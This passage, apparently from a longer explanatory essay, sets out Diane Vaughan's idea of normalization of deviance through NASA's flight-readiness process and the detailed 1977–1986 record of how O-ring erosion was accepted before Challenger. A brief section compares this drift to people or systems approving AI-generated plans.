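# Normalization of deviance: how reviewed anomalies come to be accepted, from the Space Shuttle to AI-generated plans

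## What normalization of deviance means and how NASA approved a launch

Normalization of deviance is a gradual process in which people notice a departure from what they expected or required, review it, judge it acceptable, and then treat it as normal. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan set out the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA, the US space agency, kept launching its Space Shuttle for years with a known fault in the seals of its booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven, after a long history of accepting strikes from pieces of insulating foam. The board that investigated Columbia explained both accidents much as Vaughan had explained the first. This agreement is weaker confirmation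 than an independent finding would be, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents.

### What Vaughan meant

Vaughan used "deviance" to mean hardware performance that differed from engineers' predictions, rather than in its everyday sense of bad behaviour. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), an article that drew lessons from Challenger for the US Forest Service, describes how NASA normalized such deviance. Engineers and managers first took a piece of information as a signal of potential danger. Then, in an official decision and "after consideration", they reinterpreted the same information as "acceptable and non-deviant".

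Normalization of deviance requires a prior expectation, someone who sees that events have departed from it, a review that gives reasons, and repetition. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) described how NASA accepted one anomaly in the O-rings (the rubber seals in the boosters), then accepted more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine. The first acceptance mattered most because it became the precedent for judging the next case. In *System Effects*, Vaughan added that a decision can set such a precedent without being a clear success, as long as nothing obviously goes wrong. Reviewers can then compare each new case faithfully with the last one they accepted and still end up far from the original standard without intending to.

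Suppose a car's manual calls for new brake pads once the old ones wear down to three millimetres. At a service, the mechanic measures slightly less than three but says the pads will last until the next visit because the owner drives so little, and they do. Next time they measure two and a half, and the mechanic passes them again because they are only a little thinner than pads that have already proved fine. The garage no longer works to a limit of three millimetres, though nobody chose a new limit, skipped an inspection or hid a measurement. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) quotes Vaughan as saying that normalization of deviance "applies across the board", from NASA down to a family.

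Accepting an anomaly is not in itself a mistake. Engineers knew that a reusable shuttle would come back from every flight with damage, and that no laboratory test could reproduce all the forces of a launch. In a 1981 document called "The Acceptable Risk Process", NASA told staff to analyse the remaining risks before each flight and decide whether they were tolerable. Sound judgement and drift therefore produce much the same paperwork, with a record of the anomaly, an analysis and a signature. The difference is whether the analysis explained the cause of the anomaly or only recorded that the shuttle had survived it on the last flight.

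### What the term does not cover

Vaughan began studying the Challenger case expecting to find people who had knowingly broken the rules. Davies reports that, partway through the transcripts of the commission's hearings, Vaughan realised the supposed violations were fully consistent with NASA's own procedures. In Vaughan's account, managers followed every launch-decision rule in the years before the accident and on the night before it, and the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, however, described a flawed decision process and a management structure that let safety problems bypass key managers.

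Popular usage has since moved back towards the meaning that Vaughan gave up. Even the sympathetic profile in Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, describes the deviations as departures from safety protocols. A supervisor can catch workers who knowingly skip a required step by comparing what they do with the rulebook. If Vaughan is right, that comparison would have found very little at NASA. Replacing the people involved would not have helped much either, because their successors would have inherited the same precedents.

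Automation complacency also differs from normalization of deviance. It means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right, as when an editor stops reading the changes a spell-checker makes. The flaw gets through because nobody looked, whereas in normalization somebody saw the flaw and gave reasons for tolerating it. Making reviewers slow down is therefore a sensible cure for complacency, but it may do little for reviewers who have already examined the flaw carefully and accepted it. Normalization can also turn into complacency, since a reviewer who has accepted the same flaw twenty times has less and less reason to look at it closely.

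Normalization of deviance develops over a series of decisions, so a single bad decision doesn't qualify, however terrible its result. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee has made one error that an investigator can identify. At NASA, Vaughan found, each decision seemed correct and even insignificant to the people who made it, and they recognised the direction of the series only in hindsight. After Challenger, public attention settled on a telephone conference held the night before launch. Vaughan treated that conference as one more occasion on which engineers and managers widened the limits of acceptable risk, as they had been doing for years.

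### The parts that failed

At launch, the shuttle consisted of the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew), a large external tank of liquid fuel, and two solid rocket boosters attached to the sides of the tank. An anomaly is a departure from what the designers expected of one of these parts.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster as four steel cases packed with solid fuel. Workers stacked the cases at the launch site, and the joints they closed there were called field joints. The nozzle joint connected the bottom of the booster to its exhaust nozzle. At a field joint, the lower rim of one case, called the tang, slotted into a U-shaped rim, called the clevis, on the case beneath it. Two rubber O-rings ran around the booster in grooves in the clevis. The primary O-ring was nearer the burning fuel, and the secondary was a backup. On the fuel side, workers filled the space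 between the cases with asbestos putty to keep hot gas away from the O-rings.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how Thiokol meant the joint to seal itself. When the fuel ignited, pressure would push the putty towards the rings, compressing the air in between. The air would force the primary O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis and close it. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would push the secondary ring into the gap in the same way. Thiokol had based much of this design on the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket, but with an important change. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring cases fitted tightly together, and a single O-ring behind it was meant to stop anything that got through. In the shuttle booster, the O-rings themselves took most of the pressure, with only putty in front of them.

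The pressure of ignition bent the tang and the inner part of the clevis away from each other, which engineers called joint rotation. This widened the gap that the rings had to fill and could leave the secondary ring out of contact with its sealing surface. Workers could test the rings after assembly by applying pressure through a small port between them, but this leak check pushed the primary ring the wrong way, so at ignition it had to cross its groove before it could seal.

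Two kinds of damage recur in the Challenger record: erosion, in which hot gas burns away part of an O-ring, and blow-by, in which hot gas escapes past the primary ring. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings, so at first any erosion was an anomaly.

In the Columbia accident, the relevant parts were the external tank and the orbiter's heat shield. The tank held liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at minus 423. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) explained that without insulation, the propellants would have boiled, and thick ice would have formed on the outside of the tank and could have broken off during launch. Machines therefore sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam, similar to the kind sold in hardware stores. Workers shaped thicker pieces by hand over awkward fittings, including the left and right bipod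 ramps, which covered the forward attachment between the tank and the orbiter. Foam came off in flight in pieces ranging from the size of popcorn to the size of a briefcase.

The surfaces it could hit were fragile. Tiles protected much of the orbiter from the heat of re-entry, and some parts of the heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail pressed lightly against them left a mark. The original specification required the shield to survive impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from a height of one foot. The front edge of each wing, where temperatures could reach about 2,600 degrees Fahrenheit, had 22 panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite about a quarter of an inch thick over most of its area. Gary Grant, who described the panels at the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's hearings, said that their designers had been thinking of rain,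 insects and a dropped nut or wrench. The heat shield's design made sense only if nothing struck it, and NASA's written requirements ruled out any debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from the normal wearing away of insulation under heat.

### How NASA approved a flight

Some of the bureaucracy was due to the scale of the task, since staff had to process 60 million components and thousands of countdown activities for each launch, by Vaughan's figures. NASA handled this through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of formal meetings at four levels, numbered from the top down.

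The process began at Level IV, where the contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. At Level III, the NASA project managers for each part of the shuttle reviewed those certificates. The managers for the boosters and the external tank worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and also had to present their case to its director. At Level II, every part of the programme vouched for its hardware to the shuttle programme manager at the Johnson Space Center in Texas. At Level I, about two weeks before launch, NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight led a conference with the chief engineer, the centre directors, the project managers and senior people from the contractors.

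After Level I approval, a Mission Management Team took over responsibility 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had left the orbiter after landing. One day before launch, the team held the L-1 meeting, where members closed any open work and discussed new anomalies and the weather. Senior officials encouraged staff to report problems that came up between meetings.

Vaughan called this system formal, adversarial and open to all. Its purpose was to have other specialists look for flaws in each engineering argument. Its weakness was that senior administrators and outside specialists relied on the project groups for their data and analysis, so when a project group judged an anomaly safe, that judgment reached them as a finished conclusion.

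During the review, NASA also gave the anomaly a label from a fixed vocabulary. The records of both shuttle accidents are hard to follow without knowing these terms.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 | A part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew |
| Criticality 1R | A part with a redundant backup, where total failure could have the same result |
| Waiver | Formal permission to fly although the shuttle does not meet a requirement |
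| Launch constraint | A recorded problem that staff must resolve, or show not to threaten the flight, before launch |
| In-Flight Anomaly | A problem that a named NASA organisation must resolve or prove harmless before the next launch |
| In-family | A problem that NASA has met, analysed and understood before |
| Out of family | Performance outside the expected range, or of a kind NASA has not met before |
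| Accepted risk | A known threat that NASA cannot fully remove, considers unlikely to recur, and tolerates |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A known threat that NASA judges to pose no danger to crew or vehicle |

Some of these labels did less than their names suggest. Criticality measured how bad a failure would be, not how likely it was, so Criticality 1 parts flew on every mission, and at one time the list of them ran to 978 items. The project manager who imposed a launch constraint could also waive it. Staff could resolve an In-Flight Anomaly either by removing the problem or by arguing that it was harmless and flying with the cause still in place.

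The definition of "in-family" comes closest to writing normalization into the rules. In the wording that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced, performance outside the permitted limits could count as in-family if NASA had seen it before and the programme specifically approved it. Each approval therefore widened the experience base, NASA's name for the range of anomalies that the shuttle had already survived, and the next reviewers judged new damage against that wider range. The definition of "accepted risk" covers only threats that are unlikely to recur, so it is an odd label for damage that appears flight after flight.

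### The parallel with AI-generated plans

AI systems now propose plans, such as a sequence of changes to a company's software, which a person or another AI system approves before the actions run. The reviewer's position is somewhat like that of NASA's managers. Many plans look alike, most approved plans turn out well, and some flaws appear only when the plan runs. Similarly, Columbia Magazine points out that NASA's engineers could not observe the condition of the O-rings until the vehicle came back. A reviewer who notices a small irregularity in a plan, considers it, approves the plan and sees no bad result has taken the first step that Vaughan described. The later steps are less certain to follow, because Vaughan gave considerable weight to NASA's budget and launch schedule, and people who approve AI-generated plans may not work under comparable pressure.

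## The Challenger record: how O-ring erosion was reviewed and accepted, 1977 to 1986

Thiokol learned in 1977, more than three years before the first shuttle flew, that the booster joint did not behave as designed. Over the next eight years, NASA and Thiokol reviewed the joint many times and usually recorded a reason for continuing. Most of these documents appear in *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, and in *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the report. The Commission compiled both knowing which part had failed. Managers had seen the same documents scattered among reports on hundreds of other critical parts, which made the pattern harder to see.

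### A joint that opened, 1977 to 1980

NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 largely on cost, although its selection board had ranked the company last of four bidders for design, development and verification. Officials thought the technical weaknesses would be easy to correct. They also praised the joint for its leak-check port, which they expected to reduce work at the launch site.

In the 1977 test, Thiokol pressurized a steel case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The case held, but instruments at the joint showed the tang and the clevis bending apart under load, although the company's analysis had predicted that they would press together. The gap at the primary ring opened by as much as 0.052 inch. Thiokol reported this to the Marshall Space Flight Center but did not believe it would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests to settle the matter.

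Marshall's engineers disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos for John Miller, head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, to sign. The first, in January 1978, described shims, thin metal strips that tighten the joint, as "mandatory" to prevent hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. In the second, a year later, Miller called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" because the joint made the primary ring work in a way that violated industry and government practice, and could leave the secondary ring entirely clear of its sealing surface. He added that Thiokol's contract required verifiable seals and that tests had already shown the secondary seal to be unsatisfactory.

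The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In February 1979 Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one, Precision Rubber Products, thought the joint required the ring to do more than it was intended to do, and suggested a different type of seal. No record shows that anyone told Thiokol about the visits.

Thiokol fitted shims to the joint, and later thicker shims and larger O-rings. This partial repair became the basis for certifying the joint. In 1980 a committee set up by NASA to judge the shuttle's flightworthiness asked for full-scale firings with propellant at 40 to 90°F, and for a burst test with one O-ring removed. It pointed out that one of the two rings had failed and leaked in an earlier burst test. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests met the intent of the request and that its specialists had found the safety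 factors adequate. In September the committee's propulsion group accepted the certification.

Two months later NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, which meant that it had a working backup. But according to the text of the listing, joint rotation took the squeeze off the secondary ring once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure, and nobody knew whether the ring would seal again if the primary then failed. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle programme, told the Commission that he would have classified a joint with that description as Criticality 1.

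### The first erosion and the lost backup, 1981 to 1983

After the second flight, STS-2, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inch into a primary O-ring in the right booster. It was the deepest burn found in a field joint before the Challenger accident. Yet no Flight Readiness Review for STS-3 addressed it, and Marshall staff did not give it a tracking number in their problem assessment system, although they did for other flight anomalies.

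The readiness papers, at least, omitted the first erosion, and a reasoned acceptance came only in 1984. The first erosion was therefore not yet normalization in Vaughan's sense. Thiokol did investigate it, and concluded in April 1983 that blow holes in the putty had probably focused a jet of hot gas on one point of the ring.

Meanwhile, tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the joint lost its backup as pressure rose, as Ray had argued for years. On 17 December 1982 they changed the joint's classification to Criticality 1. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the justification for flying with only one dependable ring. He cited the Titan rocket's record, leak tests, burst tests and ground firings. His case also relied partly on the secondary ring working, because he cited a test in which the joint had moved only 0.030 inch and took this to mean that the secondary ring would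 stay in place.

NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after a failure. A joint with a single seal could not meet that rule, so the programme needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the launch of STS-6. Two officials said NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly, which Weeks denied. Weeks recalled thinking of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Eleven days before Weeks signed the waiver, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, had told the Level I review that the change was not an open item.

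The new classification seems to have changed few minds. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme when NASA granted the waiver, told the Commission he had assumed the backup would work unless the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly. Neither the critical items list nor the waiver contains that qualification. Some Thiokol and Marshall documents still described the joint as 1R long after the change.

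### A limit for erosion, 1984

NASA changed its flight numbering system after STS-9, so the tenth flight was 41-B and Challenger's last was 51-L. After 41-B, in February 1984, inspectors found 0.040 inch of erosion in a field joint and 0.039 inch in a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and reviewers discussed for the first time the burns on STS-2 and the heating of two rings on STS-6.

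Thiokol argued that an O-ring would still seal after the worst possible erosion. It attributed the erosion to jets of hot gas passing through blow holes in the putty, and calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of the ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. On 8 March, Marshall's reviewers called erosion "acceptable" for the first time, and the problem report recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches".

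This was better than arguing that the shuttle had survived last time, because Thiokol had proposed a mechanism and tested a consequence. But the margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inch is only about five and a half per cent. Mulloy later told the Commission that the margin was wide, because hot-gas tests had shown a ring sealing with 0.125 inch gone and the deepest burn on a field joint was 0.053 inch, a factor of about two and a half. Alton Keel, a Commission staff member, pointed out that the readiness reviews had relied on the smaller margin. Mulloy's figure compared the ring's tolerance with the worst burn seen so far, so it was little help in predicting how deep the burn might be on a worse flight. The calculated maximum of 0.090 inch also depended on an unstated assumption, which Mulloy explained after the accident, that the primary ring had sealed.

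Some engineers objected at the time. Keith Coates of Marshall wrote that Thiokol had not shown how a ring with 0.065 inch of erosion would seal, and called its plan for resolving the problem "very weak". George Morefield, chief engineer of United Space Boosters, agreed that enough of the ring remained to do its job, but he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. The Titan had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. Morefield recommended a panel to reconsider the putty.

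At the end of March, Level I approved the next flight, 41-C, while accepting that some erosion was possible. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of the joint seals. Staff marked the order "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", so the launch did not have to wait for an answer. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but Marshall did not try to close the order until August 1985, after nine more launches.

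### How the leak check made erosion more likely

By then, Thiokol and NASA's leak check was making the burns more frequent. At low test pressure, the putty could hold the gas back by itself and hide a primary ring that did not seal. Higher pressure blew through the putty and so tested the ring, but it also left holes through which hot gas could jet onto the ring at ignition.

NASA had raised the test pressure in the field joints from 50 pounds per square inch to 200 by mission 41-B. According to the Presidential Commission, only one field-joint anomaly occurred in the first nine flights, but more than half of the later missions had erosion or blow-by there. The Commission's own flight-by-flight list supports a smaller rise, to six of the fifteen later flights, even counting a ring that was heated but not burned away. The rise was clearer in the nozzle joints, where anomalies occurred on 12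 per cent of flights when workers tested at 50 pounds, 56 per cent at 100, and 88 per cent at 200.

The leak check may not have been the only reason for the increase. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduced a Thiokol chart from August 1985 that also linked it to a new putty and more powerful motors. The original manufacturer had stopped making its putty, and the replacement stiffened in dry air and turned sticky in damp air. Since all these changes came within about a year, no one can separate their effects using the flight record.

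Thiokol and NASA knew about the trade-off. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, suggested in April 1984 that the higher leak-check pressure might be increasing erosion, and Mulloy agreed in testimony that the check could cause it. They kept the higher pressure because a ring that had never sealed seemed more dangerous than one burned to a limited depth. That choice was defensible, but it made erosion an expected result of a routine procedure, so the calculated limit became far more important.

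Later in 1984, flight 41-D had the first blow-by in a booster joint, with a little soot behind a nozzle ring and 0.046 inch of erosion. Mulloy described the erosion as "allowable", another new term, and used the term at Level I. Two flights then came back with undamaged rings.

### Damage outside the argument, 1985

Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas passed the primary O-rings in two field joints and both nozzle joints. In one field joint, soot covered 110 degrees of the circumference, and heat affected a secondary O-ring for the first time.

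The erosion in the field joints on 51-C was no deeper than 0.038 inch, well within the limit, but it had happened differently. The 1984 calculation described a jet striking a ring that had already sealed, whereas on 51-C gas had also flowed around rings before they sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described this as a race between the ring sealing and the gas eroding it. The depth of erosion on a ring that sealed in time was therefore a poor measure of how close it had come to failing.

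Mulloy sent Marshall's motor manager an urgent message asking for a history of every burn and the reasons for accepting each one. In its most detailed analysis yet, Thiokol replied that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, and concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol justified this partly by arguing that the secondary ring would hold, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring two years earlier.

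An 18-page version went to a review board at Marshall on 12 February. When Mulloy briefed Level I nine days later, the analysis had been cut to one page, which described the damage as an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and did not mention temperature. The page also cited the earlier review for 41-C, so that decision now served as a precedent for damage that the 1984 calculation did not describe.

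51-B launched on 29 April. Workers in Utah did not take its left nozzle joint apart until 25 June, by which time another shuttle had flown. The primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch, which Thiokol had by then revised down to 0.070. Only the secondary ring had kept the joint sealed, and gas had burned 0.032 inch into it.

Mulloy told the Commission that this was a new event which "we certainly did not understand". Within a week, Marshall and Thiokol had an explanation. They concluded that workers had checked that nozzle at 100 pounds per square inch, that the putty had hidden a faulty O-ring, and that a check at 200 would catch the next one. On 2 July Mulloy presented the problem to Level I as "closed", along with the first argument for tolerating erosion of a secondary ring. He did not mention how far the burn exceeded the prediction.

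Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later told Mulloy that if the nozzle calculation had failed so badly, the similar calculation for the field joints was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the 200-pound check, which he said guaranteed a ring capable of sealing. His answer was coherent but incomplete, because hot gas had got past two primary rings in 51-C's field joints even though those joints had passed the check.

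### A launch constraint that stopped no launch

In July 1985 Marshall placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. Marshall's 1980 definition of a launch constraint required either an effective remedy or good reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required showing, at each review, that the latest damage was within the experience base and that the earlier reasoning still held. This standard allowed the problem to recur as long as the damage was familiar.

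Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights, four of which came back with eroded nozzle rings. The constraint was also in force for 51-L, but Russell assumed it had been lifted because of the higher leak-check pressure. That pressure was arguably a remedy for a ring that never seals, but plainly not for erosion.

NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to Level II. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Commission's chapter on the launch decision, lists Aldrich at Level II and Jesse Moore, who chaired Level I, among the officials who did not know of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. The Commission found no mention of the constraint in any Flight Readiness Review briefing.

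On 19 August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave Headquarters its one full account of the erosion, briefing Weeks and others on every known case. They identified the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical matter and recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible. They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints were clean, had enough squeeze on the rings and passed the leak check at 200 pounds per square inch. The Presidential Commission judged this history detailed enough to have required corrective action before the next flight, which launched eight days after the briefing.

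Inside Thiokol the tone was much more urgent. In a July memo Boisjoly wrote that it had been a mistake to think the shuttle could fly "without fear of failure" while engineers worked on a solution. If a field joint failed as the 51-B nozzle had, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the secondary ring held. Thiokol's laboratory had found that when the metal moved away from a squeezed ring, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In August the company set up a task force and listed 43 possible designs for the field joint. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's ignition system, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. NASA and Thiokol still disagreed about how far the joint opened, the question the 1977 test had raised, and the test meant to settle it was unfinished when Challenger launched.

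### Closing the problem

By late 1985 reviewers were judging erosion mainly by whether they had seen it before. Flight 61-A, in October, had 0.075 inch of erosion in a nozzle joint, above the revised maximum of 0.070. Mulloy reported it to Level I as "Within previously accepted experience", which since flight 51-B had included erosion of up to 0.171 inch. The House Committee on Science and Technology said that when damage exceeded the model's maximum, NASA widened its experience base to cover it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival was an excuse to lower the standard a little.

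Marshall's tracking system had a similar weakness. It followed only anomalies outside earlier experience, and the Commission found that this allowed major problems to drop out of the reports.

In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, including test results and the work of the task force. On 10 December Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, passed the request to Marshall but noted that a full solution was some time away. Marshall staff entered "contractor closure received" on 18 December. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, they recorded that the problem "is considered closed".

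Mulloy and the motor manager, Lawrence Wear, testified that they had rejected the request and that both entries were mistakes. Mulloy said the closure explained why the constraint had not come up in the reviews for 51-L. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because Level I met on 15 January and only the December entry, which recorded a request from the contractor, could have influenced that review.

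### What reached Level I

The table shows what inspectors found on every flight with heat or gas damage to an O-ring in a field or nozzle joint, and what happened to the finding. Depths are in inches. The fourth column covers the reviews below Level I, and the last covers the Level I readiness reviews.

| Flight | Finding | Limit then in force | Disposition at Marshall | Level I review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
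| STS-2, Nov 1981 | Field joint, 0.053 | No erosion expected | Not raised | Nothing |
| STS-6, Apr 1983 | Both nozzle joints, heat only | No damage expected | Not raised | Nothing |
| 41-B, Feb 1984 | Field 0.040, nozzle 0.039 | No erosion expected | "Acceptable", under a new limit of 0.090 | Same argument, and an order to study the seals |
| 41-C, Apr 1984 | Nozzle 0.034, heat in a field joint | 0.090 | Discussed at the lowest board only | Nothing |
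| 41-D, Aug 1984 | Field 0.028, nozzle 0.046 with soot | 0.090 | "Allowable" | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, Jan 1985 | Field 0.038 and 0.010, blow-by in four joints | 0.090 | "Not desirable but is acceptable" | One page, without temperature |
| 51-D, Apr 1985 | Nozzles 0.068 and 0.011 | 0.090 | Not raised | Nothing |
| 51-B, Apr 1985 | Nozzle 0.171, never sealed; secondary 0.032 | 0.090, revised to 0.070 | Higher leak-check pressure, then a launch constraint | "Closed" |
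| 51-G, June 1985 | Nozzles 0.023 and 0.013, blow-by | 0.070 | Not raised | Nothing |
| 51-F, July 1985 | Nozzle, heat only | Experience base | Recorded as no damage | Recorded as no damage |
| 51-I, Aug 1985 | Nozzle 0.064 | Experience base | "Within experience base" | Same phrase |
| 61-A, Oct 1985 | Nozzle 0.075, blow-by in two field joints | Experience base | "Within experience base" | Nozzle erosion only, as accepted experience |
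| 61-B, Nov 1985 | Nozzles 0.039 and 0.017, blow-by | Experience base | "Within experience base" | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, Jan 1986 | Field 0.004, nozzle 0.011, blow-by | Experience base | Reviews came before inspection | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

Level I heard of O-ring damage in its readiness reviews after only six of these fourteen flights. Even then, it usually received the conclusion but little of the evidence. The papers for 51-L were several inches thick but contained nothing about O-rings at any level.

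### What the managers believed

The two official investigations reached different conclusions from this record. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch Challenger did not know the joint's recent history and probably would not have launched if they had. The House Committee on Science and Technology replied that the information was widely available and had reached all levels of shuttle management, and blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors. Mulloy, asked whom he had told about the problem, answered "Everyone, sir." The August briefing supports the committee's account of what headquarters had been told, but the readiness reviews support the Commission's account of what Moore and Aldrich heard before approving 51-L.

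Documents cannot settle this, partly because much of a review is spoken. After publishing its report, the Commission received a videotape of one of Mulloy's Level I briefings, which it had previously known only from the charts. McDonald recalled Mulloy mentioning erosion "within experience base" at the final meeting before 51-L, but the papers from that meeting list no technical issues.

A written reason may also differ from the real one. McIntosh wrote the justification for flying with a single seal and later said he had thought the joint still had a working backup. Russell's memo gave 17 technical reasons for closing the O-ring problem. When the Commission's chairman asked Russell why he would close a problem that Thiokol was still trying to fix, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

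## Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger decision and its rivals

The O-ring papers show that reviewers kept accepting the damage, but the reason is harder to see. Vaughan argues that engineers and managers sincerely believed the joint was safe enough, and that NASA's budget, habits and structure protected this belief from challenge. Others have blamed poor communication, a knowing gamble, groupthink, or managers' power over engineers. These explanations differ most over the telephone conference on the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait and their own managers overruled them.

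### How Vaughan reached her explanation

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounted her own research, including its mistakes. When Challenger broke apart, she was looking for a case of misconduct by an organisation not run for profit. Her theory was that competition and scarcity push organisations towards breaking rules, their structure gives people the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them. NASA was short of money and behind schedule, so it seemed to fit.

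The idea failed in the thirteenth month of the project, when Vaughan checked the Presidential Commission's three most controversial rule violations against NASA's procedures. For example, the commissioners took "waiving" the launch constraint to mean ignoring it, whereas at NASA it meant granting formal permission. She concluded that the constraint existed to guarantee an extra review, not to stop flights.

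That explains how Mulloy could waive the constraint, but not why Aldrich at Level II had not heard of it. NASA's rules required staff to report the constraint, so Vaughan's statement that no rules were violated looks too strong.

She then dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She called the result a historical ethnography, an attempt to work out from documents how people in another time and place made sense of what they were doing. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents on the case and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of those interviewed had never testified in public.

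Vaughan consulted Boisjoly and Ray about the engineering throughout, but did not interview the five main NASA managers until 1992. She told Davies that hindsight would distort memories of such a public event, so she wanted to form her own understanding from documents written at the time. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not remove the problem, because the 9,000 pages of transcripts also recorded the memories of people who knew the outcome and had reason to fear blame.

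Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan read beyond the booster papers and found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA's procedure required engineers to use them. Boisjoly's 1985 warning of a "catastrophe" also used a formal NASA category, which covered more than 700 parts. These terms are therefore poor evidence of recklessness, though they also don't show that the analysis behind any particular chart was sound.

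### One decision, repeated

In the reconstructed history, Vaughan found the same sequence of five steps from one flight to the next:

1. A signal of potential danger appears, such as a burned O-ring.
2. Staff officially acknowledge that the risk has increased.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. An official decision redefines the damage as an acceptable risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

The handling of flight 41-B's erosion in 1984 followed these steps closely. The fourth step set a standard, which became a precedent after a safe flight.

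Vaughan was surprised that managers and engineers took these steps together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had drawn up the charts that justified earlier launches. This is her best evidence against the idea that managers spent years ignoring their engineers.

The sequence fits the whole record less well than it fits the flights whose damage reviewers examined. Marshall's readiness reviews did not address the heat or gas damage on four of the fourteen flights that had it. One of these was STS-2, the first flight with erosion, when there was no precedent. Vaughan's model describes how people reason their way into accepting a problem, so it explains less where nobody recorded any reasoning.

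### Why nobody broke the sequence

Vaughan attributed the repetition to three mechanisms working together, none sufficient alone. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she called the first the production of culture. The engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to share the belief that the joint was an acceptable risk, and each new analysis started from that belief. Booster damage was rare on the early flights, so each case looked like a separate local fault that they could find and fix.

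In Vaughan's account, the signs of danger that seem so obvious now reached the group in three forms:

- **Mixed signals** were bad results followed by good ones. Engineers would make a repair after a damaged flight, and several clean flights would persuade them that it had worked.
- **Weak signals** came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, so that even severe damage did not cause much alarm.
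- **Routine signals** occurred so often that people began to read them as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

The categories are useful, but an analyst who knows that people discounted a signal may call it weak for that reason. Flight 51-C is a difficult case because Mulloy's urgent message and Thiokol's warning about the next flight suggest that some people involved did not consider the signal weak at the time.

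The second mechanism, the culture of production, explains why the group's belief seemed reasonable. NASA won approval for the shuttle in the 1970s by promising that it would largely pay for itself through carrying satellites and experiments. Vaughan told Retro Report, a documentary news organisation, that NASA had predicted 60 launches a year. NASA never managed more than nine in a year.

Vaughan argued that by the 1980s staff were trying to meet three demands at once: to provide the rigorous numbers NASA had prized since the Apollo moon programme, to keep to cost and schedule, and to follow a growing body of procedure. Their engineering training had prepared them for this by teaching them to expect limited money and settle for a good-enough design. A manager on the booster project told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, an expensive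 booster sank, whereas "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

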